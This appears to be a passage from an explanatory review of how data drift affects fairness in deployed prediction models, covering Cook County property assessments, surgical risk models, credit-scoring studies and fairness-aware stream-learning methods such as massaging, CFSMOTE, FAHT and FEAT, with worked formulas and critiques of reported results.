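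Liu observed this in Cook County, Illinois, which revalues one region a year, rotating among Chicago, its northern suburbs and its southern suburbs. The measure is the slope of the ratio of assessed value to sale price against sale price, with both on a logarithmic scale. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the slope was −0.46, so a home that sold for half as much as another had a ratio about 38% higher. The slope moved to −0.38 before the county revalued anything, which reduced that difference to about 30%.

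Some of the remaining slope comes from chance variation in sale prices rather than unfairness. A home that sells for an unusually high price looks under-assessed even if the assessor valued it correctly. Liu therefore also compared neighbourhood averages, where these chance differences largely cancel. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The slope between neighbourhoods went from −0.23 to +0.05, and a reassessment in 2020 accounted for only 0.03 of that change.

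In their surgical study, Davis and colleagues used models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023, one quarter at a time. The models ran on past records of real patients and outcomes, so they did not affect anyone's care.

At the start, the models were 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men. A gap like this was to be expected, because fewer women had complications and the same cut-off applied to everyone. The higher accuracy did not mean that the models worked better for women, since the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of the women who went on to have the complication. Their true positive rates were 14 and 18 points lower for women than for men, respectively.

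Over the ten years, the accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three unchanged models. The gap between Black and white patients grew in the pneumonia model, because accuracy fell faster for Black patients, but stayed stable in the readmission model. Davis and colleagues mainly report the direction and statistical significance of these trends. They used a strict significance threshold of 0.01 but did not correct for testing many trends at once.

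The pneumonia model also became fairer by another measure, the gap in calibration error between men and women. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% risk have the complication. Women started with a slightly larger error, which stayed stable while the error for men grew, so the gap narrowed. A hospital that reported only this gap would have seen an improvement, even though calibration had not improved for either group.

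### Does more drift mean more unfairness?

In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger changes in the data reliably produce larger gaps between groups. If they did, a lender could watch the application forms instead of waiting for outcomes. The researchers used four ordinary learning algorithms and seven designed to improve fairness, training on the earliest part of each data set and testing on two later parts.

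| Data | Cases | Groups compared by | Source of the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Australian university courses, 2015–2020 | 1,427 and 1,246 students | Citizenship | Observed, including the start of the pandemic |
| Bank fraud over eight months | 319,672 | Age | Synthetic records generated from real ones |
| Adult | 45,063 | Sex | Added artificially |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | Added artificially |

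None of the fairness-aware models stayed both fair and accurate across all data sets and measures. For one university course, boosted decision trees trained on data edited to remove disparities had the largest demographic parity gap in the first two periods and the smallest in the third. A developer comparing gaps in only the first period would have rejected this method.

To measure drift, Deho and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance between a feature's earlier distribution $P$ and its later distribution $Q$:

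$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They calculated it for each group, then averaged the difference between the groups over the six most influential features.

The difference in drift between groups did not predict the fairness gaps. In one university course, the difference in drift rose from 0.15 before the pandemic to 0.20 during it, but the equalized odds gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05. The group with more drift went from an error rate 6 points higher than the other group's to one 7 points lower.

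The distance ignores the direction of a change. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a regular income, and half of group B has one. The distance is 0.17 whether that share rises to 70% or falls to 30%, but group B's approval rate rises by 20 points in the first case and falls by 20 in the second. A rule based only on this distance can't distinguish the two cases.

How much the same drift changes a disparity also depends on the fairness measure. In the earlier plant-closure example, which used an identity from Asiaee and Aryan, the demographic parity gap grew to 12 points while the equal opportunity gap stayed at zero. A lender that compared the shares of approved applicants who repay would find a gap of 13 points, because that share drops from 86% to 73% in group B.

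Chance probably contributed too. The course with 1,427 students had about 240 a year. If a year's students were split equally between the two groups and the model had a 20% chance of being wrong about each student, the groups' error rates would differ by about 4 percentage points on average by chance alone. Deho and colleagues repeated each test with 200 resampled training sets, but always on the same later students, so their error bars don't include chance variation in who those students were.

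They found that gaps tended to be larger when the most influential features drifted a lot and unequally between groups. This happened in one university course, where a gap reached 28 points on one measure, while the bank data showed little drift and little unfairness. But this compares about 1,400 students with more than 300,000 bank records, and gaps due to chance are much larger among the students.

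John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, concludes the opposite, that drift and unfairness are correlated. The study used a data set built to resemble lending from 2015 to 2024, with a simulated recession in 2020 and 2021 that raised unemployment from about 5% to more than 15%. John retrained the model every year on data from all earlier years. The demographic parity gap by race ranged from about 1 to 3 points, and the equal opportunity gap from about 1 to 8, with the largest changes during the recession.

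The two findings hardly conflict because the studies had different designs. Deho and colleagues froze their models and tested whether the group that drifted more ended up worse off. John tested whether gaps changed when the whole population changed, and the model also changed every year. A recession that affects the most influential features could easily change the gaps in John's data, even if the distance isn't a useful predictor in other datasets.

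John's evidence for a correlation is also weak. The paper gives no coefficient, and with at most nine test years, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.67 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two of those years belong to the same recession. Judging by its scores, the model probably identified no more than about 4% of the borrowers who defaulted, so it flagged very few people in any group. The small demographic parity gaps are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave at a cut-off that a bank might use.

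In practice, a lender should measure the gap between groups directly. A drift alarm can be a reason to measure it sooner, but the size of the alarm does not show whether any group is worse off, or which one.

Census records also provide evidence about differences between places. Deho and colleagues cite earlier work on a newer version of the Adult data, in which models trained to be fair became markedly less fair and less accurate when the distribution of races differed by location. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.9 million American Community Survey records, all from 2021, to compare predictions of home ownership between states, with women and men as the main groups. Comparing Texas with Ohio in one year may be a useful test of a model, but it is poor evidence of how either state will change over five years.

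Hulcelle and colleagues also propose treating drift as harmful only if it worsens fairness or moves more people into regions of the data where the model is both inaccurate and uneven between groups. A lender following this rule would avoid needless retraining after other changes, but would still need recent outcomes to know which changes are harmful.

### Did overall accuracy give a warning?

In the surgical data, overall performance was a poor guide to changes in disparities. Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three models, so a hospital that tracked them would have noticed a change. But the readmission model declined the most overall, yet its gaps between Black and white patients stayed stable. The pneumonia model declined less overall, and its accuracy gap by race grew.

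A change in who applies can produce the same false alarm. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of group A and 70% of group B, and group B grows from 10% to 60% of applicants. Overall accuracy falls from 88% to 78%, but the gap between the groups is still 20 points. The original gap is now more visible in the average, though it also affects a much larger share of applicants.

In Cook County, overall accuracy did not reveal a change in disparity. When the county revalued the southern suburbs in 2023, the average error was 26.7%, essentially the same as under the old values. But the slope between neighbourhoods moved from +0.05 to −0.08, so cheap neighbourhoods went from slightly under-assessed to slightly over-assessed relative to expensive ones. In John's data, a standard measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 in every test year. That measure pools all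 groups and does not depend on the approval cut-off, so it was unlikely to reveal a gap in approvals.

### What retraining did

Cook County replaced its old valuation system with boosted decision trees and richer location data, starting with Chicago in 2021. The old system had applied the same formula across each township, which pulled values towards the middle and overvalued cheap homes. The average error in Chicago fell from 40% to 28%. When one home sold for half as much as another, its ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 35% higher under the old system and about 16% higher under the new one.

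Liu compared each reassessed region with regions the county was not reassessing at the time. In the table, a positive change means the county reduced its over-assessment of cheap homes.

| Reassessment with the new system | Change in price slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | +0.220 | 0.035 |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | +0.042 | 0.029 |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | +0.007 | 0.033 |
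| Chicago, 2024 | −0.051 | 0.061 |
| Northern suburbs, 2025 | +0.105 | 0.028 |

These standard errors are probably too small, because they treat townships as independent even though the county revalued whole regions at once. In a test that allows for this, the p-value for the Chicago effect is 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis also accounts for neighbourhood racial composition. The first three rows describe the introduction of a new system. Only the last two resemble ordinary retraining, in which new values replace earlier ones from the same kind of model, and one shows a clear improvement while the other shows no detectable effect.

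The northern suburbs had little to gain in 2022 because their average error was already low, at 17%. In the southern suburbs, rising prices had already removed the disparity between neighbourhoods. Prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods then rose by only 4% in 2023, after rising by 19% in 2022, so the new values were too high where prices had been rising fastest.

In the example with two homes, both owners were paying tax on 80% of market value. Suppose the assessor revalues the homes with a retrained model that extends the recent price trend. The model correctly values the more expensive home at $500,000 and puts the cheaper one at $165,000, but the cheaper home's price has stalled at $150,000. Its owner now pays tax on 110% of market value while the other owner pays on 100%, so retraining has made their tax treatment unequal again. If the cheaper home's price had risen to $180,000,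 the same model would have undervalued it.

Liu tried to reproduce the problem by training models on the county's archived data. Boosted trees matched or slightly beat a simple regression while price trends continued, but their error was 0.7 points higher in 2023. This fits the explanation that a flexible model follows a recent trend more closely and loses more accuracy when that trend ends. However, these were not the county's own models.

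Davis and colleagues tested a milder form of updating. A detector watched for worsening calibration across all patients, and each alarm could lead to a recalibration, which adjusts the risk scores without rebuilding the model. Over ten years this happened twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The effects on the gaps differed even between models that used the same data and the same procedure:

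| Gap | Effect of updating |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, women and men, readmission | Returned to near its initial size |
| Accuracy, women and men, mortality | Grew less than in the unchanged model |
| Accuracy, women and men, pneumonia | No detectable effect |
| Accuracy, Black and white patients, pneumonia | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Calibration, women and men, pneumonia | Larger in later years than in the unchanged model |

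Recalibrating for everyone at once can do this because the largest group mostly determines the correction. Suppose 90% of patients are men, the model predicts a 4% risk for men and 2% for women, and the true risk is 2% for both. The average prediction is 3.8%, so a correction based on all patients multiplies every score by about 0.53. Men's predicted risk falls to 2.1%, which is almost right, but women's falls from the correct 2% to 1.1%.

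Women made up about 9% of the surgical cases, so the example is close to the real proportions. The actual outcome was less harmful, because recalibrating the pneumonia model improved predictions for both sexes and the gap widened only because men gained more. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but a correction like the one in the example would be harder to defend, even though it looks just as successful in the overall figures.

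To find out whether retraining helped, a model's owner can keep the old version running and test both versions on the same new cases. Ceross and Zhu show that even this comparison can mislead. Suppose the old model approves 50% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, and the retrained one approves 50% in group A and 55% in group B. Retraining has increased the equal opportunity gap from 0 to 5 points. But with 2,000 creditworthy people from group A and 500 from group B in each period, the estimated increase averages only about 3 points, because chance variation gives the old model a measured gap of about 2 points on average. Averaging over more periods of the same size does not remove this error.

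They also simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 people per period for ten periods, to test whether retraining had changed the gap by more than half a point. One common way of constructing the interval gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the other 1,919 audits undecided. Another method, which used intervals of the same width but placed them differently around the estimate, gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. In 13 of the wrong ones, the method found a reduction that had not happened. In one of those audits, the gap was estimated to have fallen by 1.9 points when it had grown by 2.1.

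## How can a model be kept fair while it learns from a stream?

The recalibration in the surgical study was meant to make risk scores accurate for patients as a whole, so its effects on the gaps between groups were accidental. Since 2019, researchers have proposed methods that aim to reduce the gap directly while a model learns from a stream. Some change the data before the model trains on it, and others change the learning algorithm. FABBOO also corrects the model's decisions afterwards, so the next section explains how it works.

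### Swapping labels within a chunk

*Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi, 2019) describes a method that splits a stream into chunks of 1,000 cases. The current model decides on every case in a chunk, and the true outcomes arrive shortly afterwards. If the demographic parity gap in those decisions exceeds a chosen limit, the method edits the chunk before the model trains on it.

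One way to edit the chunk is massaging, which swaps outcomes. Suppose the chunk has $n_a$ and $n_b$ people from the two groups, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ of them have the favourable outcome. The method makes $M$ swaps in each group:

$$M=\frac{s_a n_b - s_b n_a}{n_a+n_b}$$

This is the number that makes $(s_a-M)/n_a$ equal to $(s_b+M)/n_b$.

Suppose that in a chunk of 20 borrowers, 8 of the 12 in group A repaid (67%) and 2 of the 8 in group B did (25%). Then $M$ = (8 × 8 − 2 × 12)/20 = 2, so the method relabels two defaulters in group B as repayers and two repayers in group A as defaulters. Both groups then have a repayment rate of 50%. The method trains a simple extra model on the chunk to pick the defaulters in group B who look most like repayers and the repayers in group A who look most like defaulters. Changing these borderline cases should disturb the main model least.

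Reweighting is gentler because it leaves the outcomes alone. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

In the same chunk, repayers in group A make up 40% of the cases. If group and outcome were unrelated, they would make up 60% × 50% = 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.75. Defaulters in group A get 1.5, repayers in group B get 2 and defaulters in group B get 0.67. The weighted repayment rate is again 50% in both groups.

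*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) adapts this formula to single cases by replacing the chunk's shares with moving averages that favour recent data. It also limits how large or small a weight can get. Without a limit, each repayer in group B would count as 20 people if such repayers fell to 1% of recent cases while the other shares stayed the same.

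Iosifidis and colleagues tested both edits on the Adult census records in their original order. They set the limit on the gap to zero, so the method corrected nearly every chunk. The best result came from massaging with a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies each person by the outcomes of the ten most similar people in the previous chunk. The gap fell from 19 to 4 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about one point. Reweighting had no effect on this model, which ignores weights. With decision trees, continuing to train the old model on corrected chunks worked better than starting again after each alarm.

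Later tests were much less favourable. Zhang and Bifet, in *FEAT*, ran the method on Adult in random order and found a gap of 22.2 points with 75.5% accuracy, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody (76%). An ordinary decision tree for streams had almost the same gap, 22.6 points, with 83.9% accuracy. Badar, Fisichella and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes*, found a gap of 52 points with massaging on a set of loan records, compared with 5.6 points for a boosting method that ignores fairness.

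The choice of model may explain part of the difference. In the 2019 tests, naive Bayes, a simple probability model, stayed unfair even with massaging. Equal repayment rates in the training data don't guarantee equal decisions, because other features still carry information about the group. If most high earners are in group A, a model that learns to approve high earners will approve mostly people in group A, even after four swaps.

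Badar and colleagues also object that massaging deals only with the current chunk. Suppose a lender's first chunk has 500 applicants from each group and an approval gap of 20 points, and the next nine chunks of the same size have no gap. The cumulative gap falls to 2 points, but only because the early decisions are now a smaller share of the total. Group B is still 100 approvals short, and massaging does nothing to make up for them. Massaging also leaves the lender with false repayment records, so the same model would estimate expected losses poorly.

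### Creating cases for the smallest subgroups

Many streams also have class imbalance, and a common remedy is to create artificial cases of the rare outcome. SMOTE, the best-known technique, picks a real case $x$ with that outcome and one of its nearest neighbours $x'$ with the same outcome, and places a new case at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u(x'-x),\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

C-SMOTE creates artificial cases on a stream by combining real ones from a window of recent cases. For example, two borrowers aged 30 and 50 with incomes of $30,000 and $40,000 could produce an artificial borrower aged 35 with an income of $32,500.

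Balancing the outcomes in a dataset can leave the groups as unequal as before. In *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023) balanced a set of bank marketing records by copying those of customers who had subscribed to a deposit. This added 11,788 records, but only 15% of them were for customers in the disadvantaged group.

*Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) therefore balances groups and outcomes together. Its method, CFSMOTE, sorts the cases in its window into four subgroups. For a lender, these would be the repayers and defaulters in group A and in group B. If a subgroup's share falls below a minimum, CFSMOTE creates artificial members until the share is large enough. The minimum in the experiments was 24.5%, so the four subgroups were almost equal in size after balancing.

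Suppose the window contains 40 repayers and 20 defaulters from group A, and 10 repayers and 30 defaulters from group B. CFSMOTE would add 17 defaulters to group A, and 27 repayers and 7 defaulters to group B. These three subgroups would then have 37 members each, close to the 40 repayers in group A. The repayment rate would fall from 67% to 52% in group A and rise from 25% to 50% in group B. Reweighting achieves much the same balance by using weights instead of new cases.

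The window grows as long as the data seem stable. A drift detector called ADWIN checks whether an older and a newer part of the recent record have clearly different averages. If they do, CFSMOTE drops the cases from before the change and stops counting the artificial cases made from them. One detector tracks the share of each outcome, and another tracks the share of each group. They would miss some important changes, such as two equally large groups exchanging repayment rates of 60% and 40%. Neither share would change, so CFSMOTE would keep making artificial borrowers from outdated cases. A third detector tracks the model's errors and can reset the model, but it does not clear the window.

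CFSMOTE applies a flip test to every case, real or artificial, before the model trains on it. The test compares the predictions for the case before and after the protected attribute is changed. If a borrower would be approved as a man and rejected as a woman, CFSMOTE leaves the case out of training. The test does not detect proxies, so a model that ignores sex but relies on an occupation held mostly by men would always pass.

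On Adult, with the same kind of decision tree and ten random orderings, the results were:

| | C-SMOTE | CFSMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 78.36 | 76.09 |
| Demographic parity gap | 30.84 | 20.17 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 12.21 | 3.04 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 22.32 | 12.44 |
| Predictions that change with recorded sex | 1.14 | 0.83 |

In the Adult data itself, about 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income, a gap of 19.45 points. Lammers and colleagues conclude that C-SMOTE adds unfairness while CFSMOTE preserves the disparity in the data, but the ratios they report suggest a more complicated explanation. C-SMOTE predicted a high income for roughly 49% of men and 18% of women, so women's rate was still a little over a third of men's, as in the data. The absolute gap grew because C-SMOTE made more positive predictions for both groups. CFSMOTE predicted a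 high income for about 41% of men and 21% of women, a more equal ratio than in either C-SMOTE's predictions or the data.

The four-way balancing probably produced most of the effect. Even with C-SMOTE, changing a person's recorded sex altered only about 1% of predictions, so the flip test can't have removed many cases. Lammers and colleagues did not test the two parts separately.

On the KDD census records, however, where only 6% of people have a high income, CFSMOTE raised balanced accuracy from 78.8% to 80.1% and reduced the equal opportunity gap from 9.0 to 1.3 points.

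Lammers and colleagues also compared CFSMOTE with FABBOO and with FAHT, a decision tree that accounts for fairness as it grows. For this test, they used CFSMOTE to train a forest of ten trees. The figures are for the Adult dataset, in percent or percentage points.

| | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Predictions that change with recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
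| CFSMOTE | 79.2 | 20.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| FABBOO, aiming at equal opportunity | 78.8 | 18.3 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| FABBOO, aiming at demographic parity | 76.8 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 |
| FAHT | 70.6 | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |

FABBOO almost eliminated whichever gap it was set to reduce. But when it was set to reduce the demographic parity gap, nearly a third of its predictions depended on the person's recorded sex, and the equal opportunity gap was 18 points. CFSMOTE is the better choice for getting similar error rates with little direct use of sex, but a poor one for equalizing approval rates. On the KDD records, CFSMOTE had the highest balanced accuracy, 83.0%, but its equal opportunity gap was 4.8 points, compared with 1.8 for the version of FABBOO set to reduce that gap.

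FS2, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, also creates artificial cases. It groups similar people into clusters, discards the 20% of cases that fit their cluster worst, and creates new cases by combining only those from the same cluster. Its drift detector monitors fairness as well as accuracy. On four streams, FS2 had the best or joint best score in 12 of 16 comparisons with FAHT, FABBOO, C-SMOTE and a boosting method. On the bank marketing records, its demographic parity gap was 2 points, compared with 5 for FABBOO and 34 for C-SMOTE. These tests predate CFSMOTE, and Lammers and colleagues did not include FS2 in their comparison, so it is unclear whether FS2 or CFSMOTE works better.

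### How a tree decides when to split

The other family of methods mostly builds on the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree designed for streams. A decision tree sends each applicant through a series of questions to a leaf, and in the basic version everyone in a leaf gets the same decision. Choosing the questions for an ordinary tree requires repeated passes through the full data set, which is impossible on a stream. A Hoeffding tree starts as a single leaf that keeps counts of the cases it has received. When the counts show clearly enough which question is best, the leaf splits, and the new leaves start counting.

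The usual measure of a question's value is information gain. It is based on entropy, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are. If a share $p$ of people in a leaf repay, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 when half repay and 0 when everyone or no one does. The information gain of question $Q$ on data $D$ is the reduction in entropy, with each branch $D_v$ weighted by its size:

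$$IG(D,Q)=H(D)-\sum_v \frac{|D_v|}{|D|}H(D_v)$$

The best question in a small sample may be best only by chance, so the algorithm waits until its lead over the second-best exceeds the Hoeffding bound:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases in the leaf, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $R$ is the range of the score, which is 1 for information gain with two outcomes. With $\delta$ at one in a million, the bound is 0.083 after 1,000 cases and 0.026 after 10,000. If the best question leads the second best by 0.05, the leaf can split after about 2,800 cases. If the two are almost equally good, the leaf splits anyway once the bound falls below a preset limit.

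### FAHT's fairness rule, worked through

Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, kept this procedure but changed the score. They defined fairness gain as the reduction in the gap between groups:

$$FG(D,Q)=|\text{Disc}(D)|-\sum_v\frac{|D_v|}{|D|}\,|\text{Disc}(D_v)|$$

$\text{Disc}$ is the difference between the groups' shares of favourable outcomes in the recorded data. The combined score, fair information gain, is $IG \times FG$, or $IG$ when $FG$ is zero. Zhang and Ntoutsi multiplied the two gains rather than adding them because the gains can differ greatly in scale, and because the product is negative for any question that widens the gap.

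A leaf might hold 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B repay. The gap is 0.20 and the entropy is 1. The tree could split the leaf by whether applicants own a home or by whether they have a steady job.

| Branch | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 48 of 60 repay | 16 of 20 repay | 0 |
| Others | 12 of 40 repay | 24 of 80 repay | 0 |
| Steady job | 41 of 51 repay | 30 of 50 repay | 0.20 |
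| No steady job | 19 of 49 repay | 10 of 50 repay | 0.19 |

For home ownership, the branches have entropies of 0.722 and 0.881, so the information gain is 1 − (0.4 × 0.722 + 0.6 × 0.881) = 0.182. The gap disappears within both branches, so the fairness gain is 0.20 and the combined score is 0.182 × 0.20 = 0.036. For a steady job, the information gain is 0.125, the fairness gain is 0.004 and the combined score is 0.0005. FAHT therefore ranks home ownership higher.

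But splitting on home ownership is the less fair choice if the lender wants equal approval rates. If the tree stopped here, it would approve homeowners, 80% of whom repay, and reject everyone else, so it would approve 60% of group A and 20% of group B. Splitting on whether applicants have a steady job would have made those rates 51% and 50%. The fairness gain measures gaps in recorded outcomes within each branch, whereas the gap in the tree's decisions depends on how the groups are distributed between branches. Further splits could shrink or widen that gap, but the score does not measure it at any stage.

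The exception for a fairness gain of zero also makes the rule unstable. If one of the group A repayers with a steady job had no steady job, the fairness gain for the steady-job question would be exactly zero. The question's score would then be its full information gain, 0.119, and FAHT would rank it first.

The rule lowered the gap on real data. On Adult in random order, the gap was 22.6 points with the ordinary Hoeffding tree and 16.3 with FAHT, while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.8%. On the KDD census records, the gap fell from 6.8 to 3.2 points and accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3%. On Adult, the first question in the ordinary tree was about capital gains, which are more common among men, while the first in FAHT was about age. FAHT's trees were also smaller, perhaps because multiplying by a fairness gain well below 1 shrinks the differences in score between candidate questions.

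Zhang and Ntoutsi also counted the women for whom each tree predicted a high income, and these counts show where the improvement came from:

| | Women predicted a high income | Share of women | Implied share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary tree | 837 of 16,192 | 5.2% | 27.8% |
| Adult, FAHT | 1,050 of 16,192 | 6.5% | 22.8% |
| KDD, ordinary tree | 1,787 of 155,775 | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| KDD, FAHT | 1,388 of 155,775 | 0.9% | 4.1% |

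On Adult, about four fifths of the reduction came from fewer positive predictions for men. On the KDD records, positive predictions fell for women too, and the gap shrank only because they fell more for men. Zhang and Ntoutsi interpret a statistical test on these counts as evidence that the rule benefited women on both data sets, but the KDD counts suggest the opposite.

Four groups of researchers reran FAHT on Adult between 2020 and 2025 and reported gaps of 16.4 to 17.2 points, close to the original result. Later tests also confirmed its weakness with rare outcomes. Lammers and colleagues found that it identified only 20% of high earners in the KDD records. An earlier test on New York police records had found almost no gap because FAHT identified almost no felonies. Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 17 points on New York police records, with 28% of felonies identified. They used a different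 form of the cumulative gap, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but this would hardly explain the difference in felonies identified.

### Replacing branches when the data change

A Hoeffding tree never removes a split. If the top split is on home ownership and home ownership stops predicting repayment, that split stays and the algorithm can only add more below it. Zhang and Bifet's FEAT tree puts an ADWIN detector at each split to monitor the error rate below it. If errors increase, FEAT starts growing a replacement branch on new cases and swaps it in if it proves more accurate. This comparison doesn't include fairness, so FEAT could replace a branch with one that is more accurate but has a wider gap between groups.

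FEAT also drops the size weights from the fairness gain, so disparities in small branches count as much as those in large ones. Zhang and Bifet argue that discrimination is no less serious when it affects few people. Their argument is reasonable, but summing unweighted gaps penalizes questions with many possible answers. If the overall gap is 0.20 and a question about region creates ten branches with gaps of 0.05 each, the gain is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, even though the gap in every branch is smaller than the original 0.20.

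On Adult, FEAT had a gap of 15.3 points and 84.0% accuracy, slightly better than FAHT on both. When the same drift-adapting tree used FAHT's weighted rule instead, the gap was 19.1 points, so the improvement in fairness came from FEAT's new rule rather than adaptation. The cases were in random order, so there was little drift to adapt to.

On the KDD records, the gap between women and men was only 1.25 percentage points, but it couldn't have been large because FEAT predicted a high income for so few people. It did so for fewer than 2,000 of the 155,775 women, or about 1.3%. Adding the gap gives about 2.5% of men. About 10% of men in the data have a high income, so FEAT can have identified at most about a quarter of them.

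Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Online Decision Trees with Fairness*, added a setting for how much fairness should matter. Their tree, 2CFAHT, is related to another called 2FAHT from the same year. It uses FEAT's unweighted fairness gain, $UFG$, in an exponent:

$$\text{score}=IG\times e^{\gamma\cdot UFG}$$

With $\gamma=0$, this is ordinary information gain, and a larger $\gamma$ favours fairer splits. The exponent removes the jump at zero. With $\gamma=1$, a question with a fairness gain of 0.10 gets only 1.09 times the weight of one with 0.01, instead of ten times. When a branch deteriorates, the method adjusts $\gamma$ for the replacement. For example, if accuracy has fallen by 5% of its earlier value and fairness has not worsened, $\gamma$ falls by 5%. If only fairness has worsened, $\gamma$ rises.

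Zhang and Zhao sorted their streams by race to imitate drift and report gaps of 11.2 points on Adult and 0.9 on the KDD records, the lowest among these trees. Several of their other figures match those for FEAT to two decimal places, even though the FEAT tests used randomly ordered streams. That would be a surprising coincidence, so the results need an independent rerun before anyone relies on them.

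### Adjusting counts, distances and weights

Badar and colleagues changed a naive Bayes model, which estimates how common each feature is among repayers and among defaulters and treats the features, including the applicant's group, as independent when it combines these estimates. When the cumulative demographic parity gap exceeds a tiny limit, their method moves a fraction $\lambda$ of group B's defaulter count to its repayer count, and the same fraction of group A's repayer count to its defaulter count. It repeats this after each new case until the gap closes, and reverses the direction if group A is approved less often.

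If group B has 400 repayers and 600 defaulters, and group A has 600 repayers and 400 defaulters, one adjustment with $\lambda=0.001$ moves only 0.6 of a person between the two counts in each group. After about 180 adjustments, ignoring new cases, the counts are equal and membership of group B no longer lowers the estimated chance of repayment. Further adjustments make membership an advantage, which offsets other features that disadvantage group B. The method corrects the gap by treating otherwise identical applicants differently according to their group. Because it uses cumulative decisions, it can compensate for imbalances from earlier in the stream, which massaging cannot do.

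The value of $\lambda$ matters a lot. The table gives the results on Adult.

| $\lambda$ | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75.1% | Fell to zero at once |
| 0.001 | 78.6% | Small and stable after about 20,000 cases |
| 0.0001 | 79.9% | Still falling at the end |
| 0.00001 | 80.4% | Did not fall |

With $\lambda=0.001$ and extra weight for rare outcomes, the method kept the final cumulative gap below 0.6 points on all eight data sets in the 2022 test. Its balanced accuracy was higher than FABBOO's on seven of them. However, Badar and colleagues chose the settings by trying different values on recorded streams, and a lender can't replay a live stream to do the same.

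A nearest-neighbour model can be adjusted through its measure of similarity, since it has no split or group count to change. In *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimisation for Fairness-aware Self Adjusting Memory Classifiers in Data Streams*, Amarasinghe, Pham and colleagues (2024) gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1 in that measure, so a feature with a weight of 0 does not affect which cases count as similar. Their method, EMOSAM, keeps a short-term memory of current cases and a long-term memory of older cases that are still consistent with the current ones.

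EMOSAM smooths the fairness gaps from the last five windows of 1,000 cases. If the smoothed gap is at least 10 points and the latest gap is larger than the smoothed one, an evolutionary search tries different sets of weights. It keeps every set that no other set beats on both accuracy and fairness. Suppose three sets have accuracies of 82%, 80% and 79%, and gaps of 12, 6 and 8 points. The search discards the third, because the second is more accurate and fairer, and keeps the other two. The models with the remaining sets then vote on each new case.

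Compared with the same nearest-neighbour model without the search, EMOSAM reduced the average gap from 39.6 to 26.9 points on Dutch census records and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 79.4%. On Adult, the gap fell only from 13.1 to 12.0 points. On two other data sets, the gaps were too small to trigger a search. FABBOO had a smaller gap on five of the six data sets but lower accuracy on all six.

EMOSAM's success on the bank marketing records, where the gap fell from 11.9 to 1.8 points, is doubtful. Because 88.7% of the customers did not subscribe, a model that always predicted "no" would have had no gap and 88.7% accuracy, slightly above EMOSAM's average of 88.2%. Amarasinghe and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy, which would have shown whether EMOSAM identified any subscribers.

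*Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests* (2023) introduced Aranyani, which uses a forest of oblique trees. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, while an oblique tree tests whether a weighted combination of features, such as 0.6 times income plus 0.4 times years in a job, exceeds a threshold. A small change in the weights can move a few applicants to the other side of the threshold without replacing the test. Aranyani targets demographic parity, but it can also use equal opportunity or equalized odds and handle more than two groups.

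### Missing outcomes and past decisions

In all these experiments, the model receives the true outcome of every case soon after the decision, but a lender has no outcomes for the people it rejects. In the table of 200 decisions, massaging could relabel some of group B's defaulters, and CFSMOTE could create artificial repayers by combining the 28 real ones. But if the twelve creditworthy people the lender refused mostly had irregular incomes, neither method would add anyone like them to the data. A fairer splitting rule would not help either, because the tree would have no counts for them.

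Changing what a model learns also affects only later decisions. If massaging reveals a large gap in a chunk of 1,000 applicants, the lender has already answered all of them. With smaller chunks, the lender would make fewer decisions before each correction, but the estimated gap would depend more on chance, and a method that allows no gap would keep swapping labels to correct noise.

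## Can unfair decisions be corrected as they are made?

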